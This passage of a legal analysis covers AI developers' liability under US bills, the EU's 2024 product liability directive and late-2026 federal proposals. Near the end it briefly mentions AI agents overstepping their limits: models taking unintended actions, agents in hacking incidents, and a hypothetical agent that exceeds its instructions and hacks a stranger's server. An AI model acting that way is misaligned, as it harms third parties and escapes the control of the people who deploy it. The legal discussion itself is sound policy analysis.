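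Other provisions would increase the share of harm that developers pay for, and so make calibrated answers more likely to be profitable under strict liability. Plaintiffs could recover their lawyers' fees, which would make smaller claims worth bringing. They would also have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which would help people who learn late that a chatbot's answer was wrong. "Harm" includes financial and reputational injury, so a client who lost a case because of an invented citation might be able to sue the developer.

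The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* quotes Hawley's comparison with a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. The bill's supporters include the Tech Justice Law Project, one AI company (Bria AI) and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers.

Lanphear expected the bill to fail in its original form. She objects that its findings attribute teenagers' deaths to chatbots before any court has ruled on the question. The bill would also let plaintiffs prove a design claim without identifying the specific defect if the injury is of a kind that "ordinarily" results from one, and she doubts that a judge could tell when an injury meets that test. A model's behavior depends on its training, its safeguards and the user's prompt, so what is ordinary is hard to define. States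 could adopt similar rules without waiting for Congress. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, has much the same structure.

### How the ban on liability limits changes a disclaimer's value

Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would forbid contract terms that waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm. Such terms would be unenforceable, and users could sue a developer for including them. The ban would also cover developers' contracts with the businesses that deploy AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants strict liability for the most advanced AI, complains that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies.

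Under the ban, courts would probably refuse to enforce the limits on liability in OpenAI's terms of service if those limits were unreasonable. The ban wouldn't affect the advice not to treat ChatGPT's output as the sole source of truth, because telling people that a product makes mistakes doesn't limit anyone's liability. A court would assess that advice as a warning, by asking how much it told an ordinary user about the risk.

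A disclaimer would then protect a developer only to the extent that it informed users. A sentence in terms of service that few people open would offer little protection, while a flag on a doubtful answer about verapamil could be a strong defense. Without the liability limits, a general notice would probably succeed less often, so developers would have more reason to flag doubtful answers.

A developer whose boilerplate reminds every user that AI makes mistakes could still argue that the risk has become obvious and needs no further warning. Courts could limit that argument by following Judge Calabresi's reasoning in the meat grinder case.

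The ban could also make more of developers' records public. Many companies require customers to settle disputes in private arbitration, which produces few public documents. The ban seems to cover clauses that rule out going to court, although companies would argue that the Federal Arbitration Act, an older law that protects arbitration clauses, still applies.

### Europe's strict liability for software

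The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It treats software as a product, whether installed on a device or used over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Injured people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses.

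Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, what instructions came with it, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether it can learn after its release. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A manufacturer also can't limit its liability to injured people by contract, and section 201 of the AI LEAD Act has a similar rule.

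It is less clear whether a false answer counts as a defect. The preamble excludes "information" from the definition of a product, giving e-books and media files as examples. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the harm came from the advice, not the paper it was printed on.

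A developer sued over the Paxlovid answer would rely on *Krone*. The patient would reply that a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice, whereas a chatbot's function is to generate answers, so one that generates false answers is malfunctioning. The patient's argument seems stronger, particularly for a product sold as a health assistant, but no court has applied the new directive to a chatbot's answers.

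In a June ruling under other rules, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Google argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". In *Walters*, by contrast, warnings to users helped OpenAI win.

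### Evidence and presumptions

Courts in much of continental Europe have never had anything like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile its existing evidence in an understandable form, but it doesn't have to run new tests.

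The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, with help from several presumptions. The court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm.

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to show this difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

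The last presumption weakens the "immunity for ignorance" that Wagner described. A developer that never studied how its chatbot affects vulnerable users would have no studies to hand over, but the missing evidence would no longer guarantee that it wins the case. Wagner proposed tying the burden of proof to the company's testing. The directive instead ties it to how hard the case is to prove, so a developer with excellent records benefits only indirectly, by having better evidence for a rebuttal.

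The development-risk defense lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on the market or under the manufacturer's control. The test is objective and depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the manufacturer actually knew, as the Court of Justice held in a 1997 case against the United Kingdom. A developer therefore can't use the defense for errors it could have found by asking its own chatbot 500 questions, but it might use it for a psychological effect that emerges after years of use. The test applies for as long as the developer controls the product, so a company that runs its own chatbot has to keep up with new research.

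### Are strictly liable developers indifferent to disclosure?

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a strictly liable firm earns the same whether it reveals a risk or hides it. The directive won't produce quite that result, because it differs from the model in several ways.

The firm in the model pays for all the harm it causes, but the directive makes developers pay only for harm caused by defects, and only when someone makes a claim. A developer can therefore still profit by hiding a risk, as in the earlier example of partial compensation.

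Disclosure can also reduce a developer's liability. Courts can reduce damages when the injured person was careless, so a developer is better off if it flagged an answer as uncertain and the user ignored the flag. Disclosure also affects how much safety people are entitled to expect. If a developer states prominently that nobody has tested its hospital software on children, it is harder to argue that doctors were entitled to rely on it for a child. In both cases, specific warnings help the developer more than general ones.

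Disclosing a flaw may help people prove their claims against the developer. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot would injure 100 users, with damages of €10,000 each, and 30% of them would win compensation if the developer said nothing. The developer would pay €300,000. If publishing the flaw prevented 20 of those injuries, it would save the developer money as long as the share of successful claims among the other 80 users stayed below 37.5%, which is a quarter higher than the original 30%.

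If claimants can obtain test results through a court order, publishing them adds little to what claimants can prove. But publication also tells people that they have a claim. Without it, some may never sue, and a legal presumption in claimants' favor can't help them. The directive will probably encourage developers to disclose flaws that users can act on and would notice anyway, but developers still have a reason not to disclose flaws that users can neither avoid nor detect.

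### Application and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until December 9, 2026, to pass theirs. If a state is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive in a suit against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. States also have some choice over the development-risk defense. Finland and Luxembourg left it out of their laws under the 1985 rules, and the new directive lets states keep such exclusions if they notify the European Commission.

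Products already on the market by December 9 stay under the old rules. This exemption matters less for AI than for cars, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification is a software update. A major new version of a chatbot released in 2027 would fall under the new rules.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's output. It could have helped people the product rules don't cover, such as someone who loses money because an AI system wrongly rejects a loan application. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October, because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with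 purely financial or reputational losses still depend on each country's own law, as in the German case against Google.

### Federal proposals in late 2026

The US has no comparable law, and recent federal drafts differ on whether to rely on lawsuits or regulators. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a March draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The Fulcrum (2026) contrasts it with a "light-touch" framework under which Congress would avoid open-ended liability and developers wouldn't be liable for other people's misuse of their tools.

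In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the draft would require outside audits and protect whistleblowers, which would make it harder to keep bad test results private.

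The draft would also preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Ordinary failure-to-warn claims would probably survive, because they come from general tort law that applies to every product. Critics such as Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would prevent states from responding to new harms. The draft could slightly reduce disclosure about everyday errors, such as wrong drug advice, because it would remove some state requirements and the reports it would require concern catastrophes.

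Senate negotiators were considering a similar exchange in September. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. They hadn't published a text. If companies needed government approval to release a model, they might argue, as Monsanto did with its pesticide label, that federal approval preempts state failure-to-warn claims. The argument's success would depend on the wording of the preemption clause.

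The Trump administration has spoken in favor of liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. On October 9, after Anthropic reported unintended actions by its models, the administration's new AI task force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the task force did not specify the consequences. She also reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do.

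Several proposals are meant to fill that gap. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc.

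On October 7, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It would also hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

The CLAIM Act would affect disclosure differently from a rule that protects users. If an AI agent hacks a stranger's server, a warning in the model card is no defense, because the stranger never saw it and couldn't have acted on it. The developer would still have a financial reason to tell its customers when an agent tends to exceed its instructions, since it would pay for the damage and informed customers can supervise the agent more closely. It would have less reason to tell the public, because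 disclosure would do little to help potential victims protect themselves and might show them whom to sue.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan released her draft. Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections and take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats plan to require independent testing of advanced AI, strengthen consumer protection, and perhaps clarify when AI companies are liable. Mandatory independent testing would address the main weakness of the RISE Act, because developers could no longer avoid the 30-day deadline by not looking for flaws. The plans don't yet include a specific bill,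 and President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and a member will have to reintroduce it. Neither Lummis nor Durbin ran for reelection in 2026, so the RISE Act will need a new lead sponsor. Hawley remains in the Senate and could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act.
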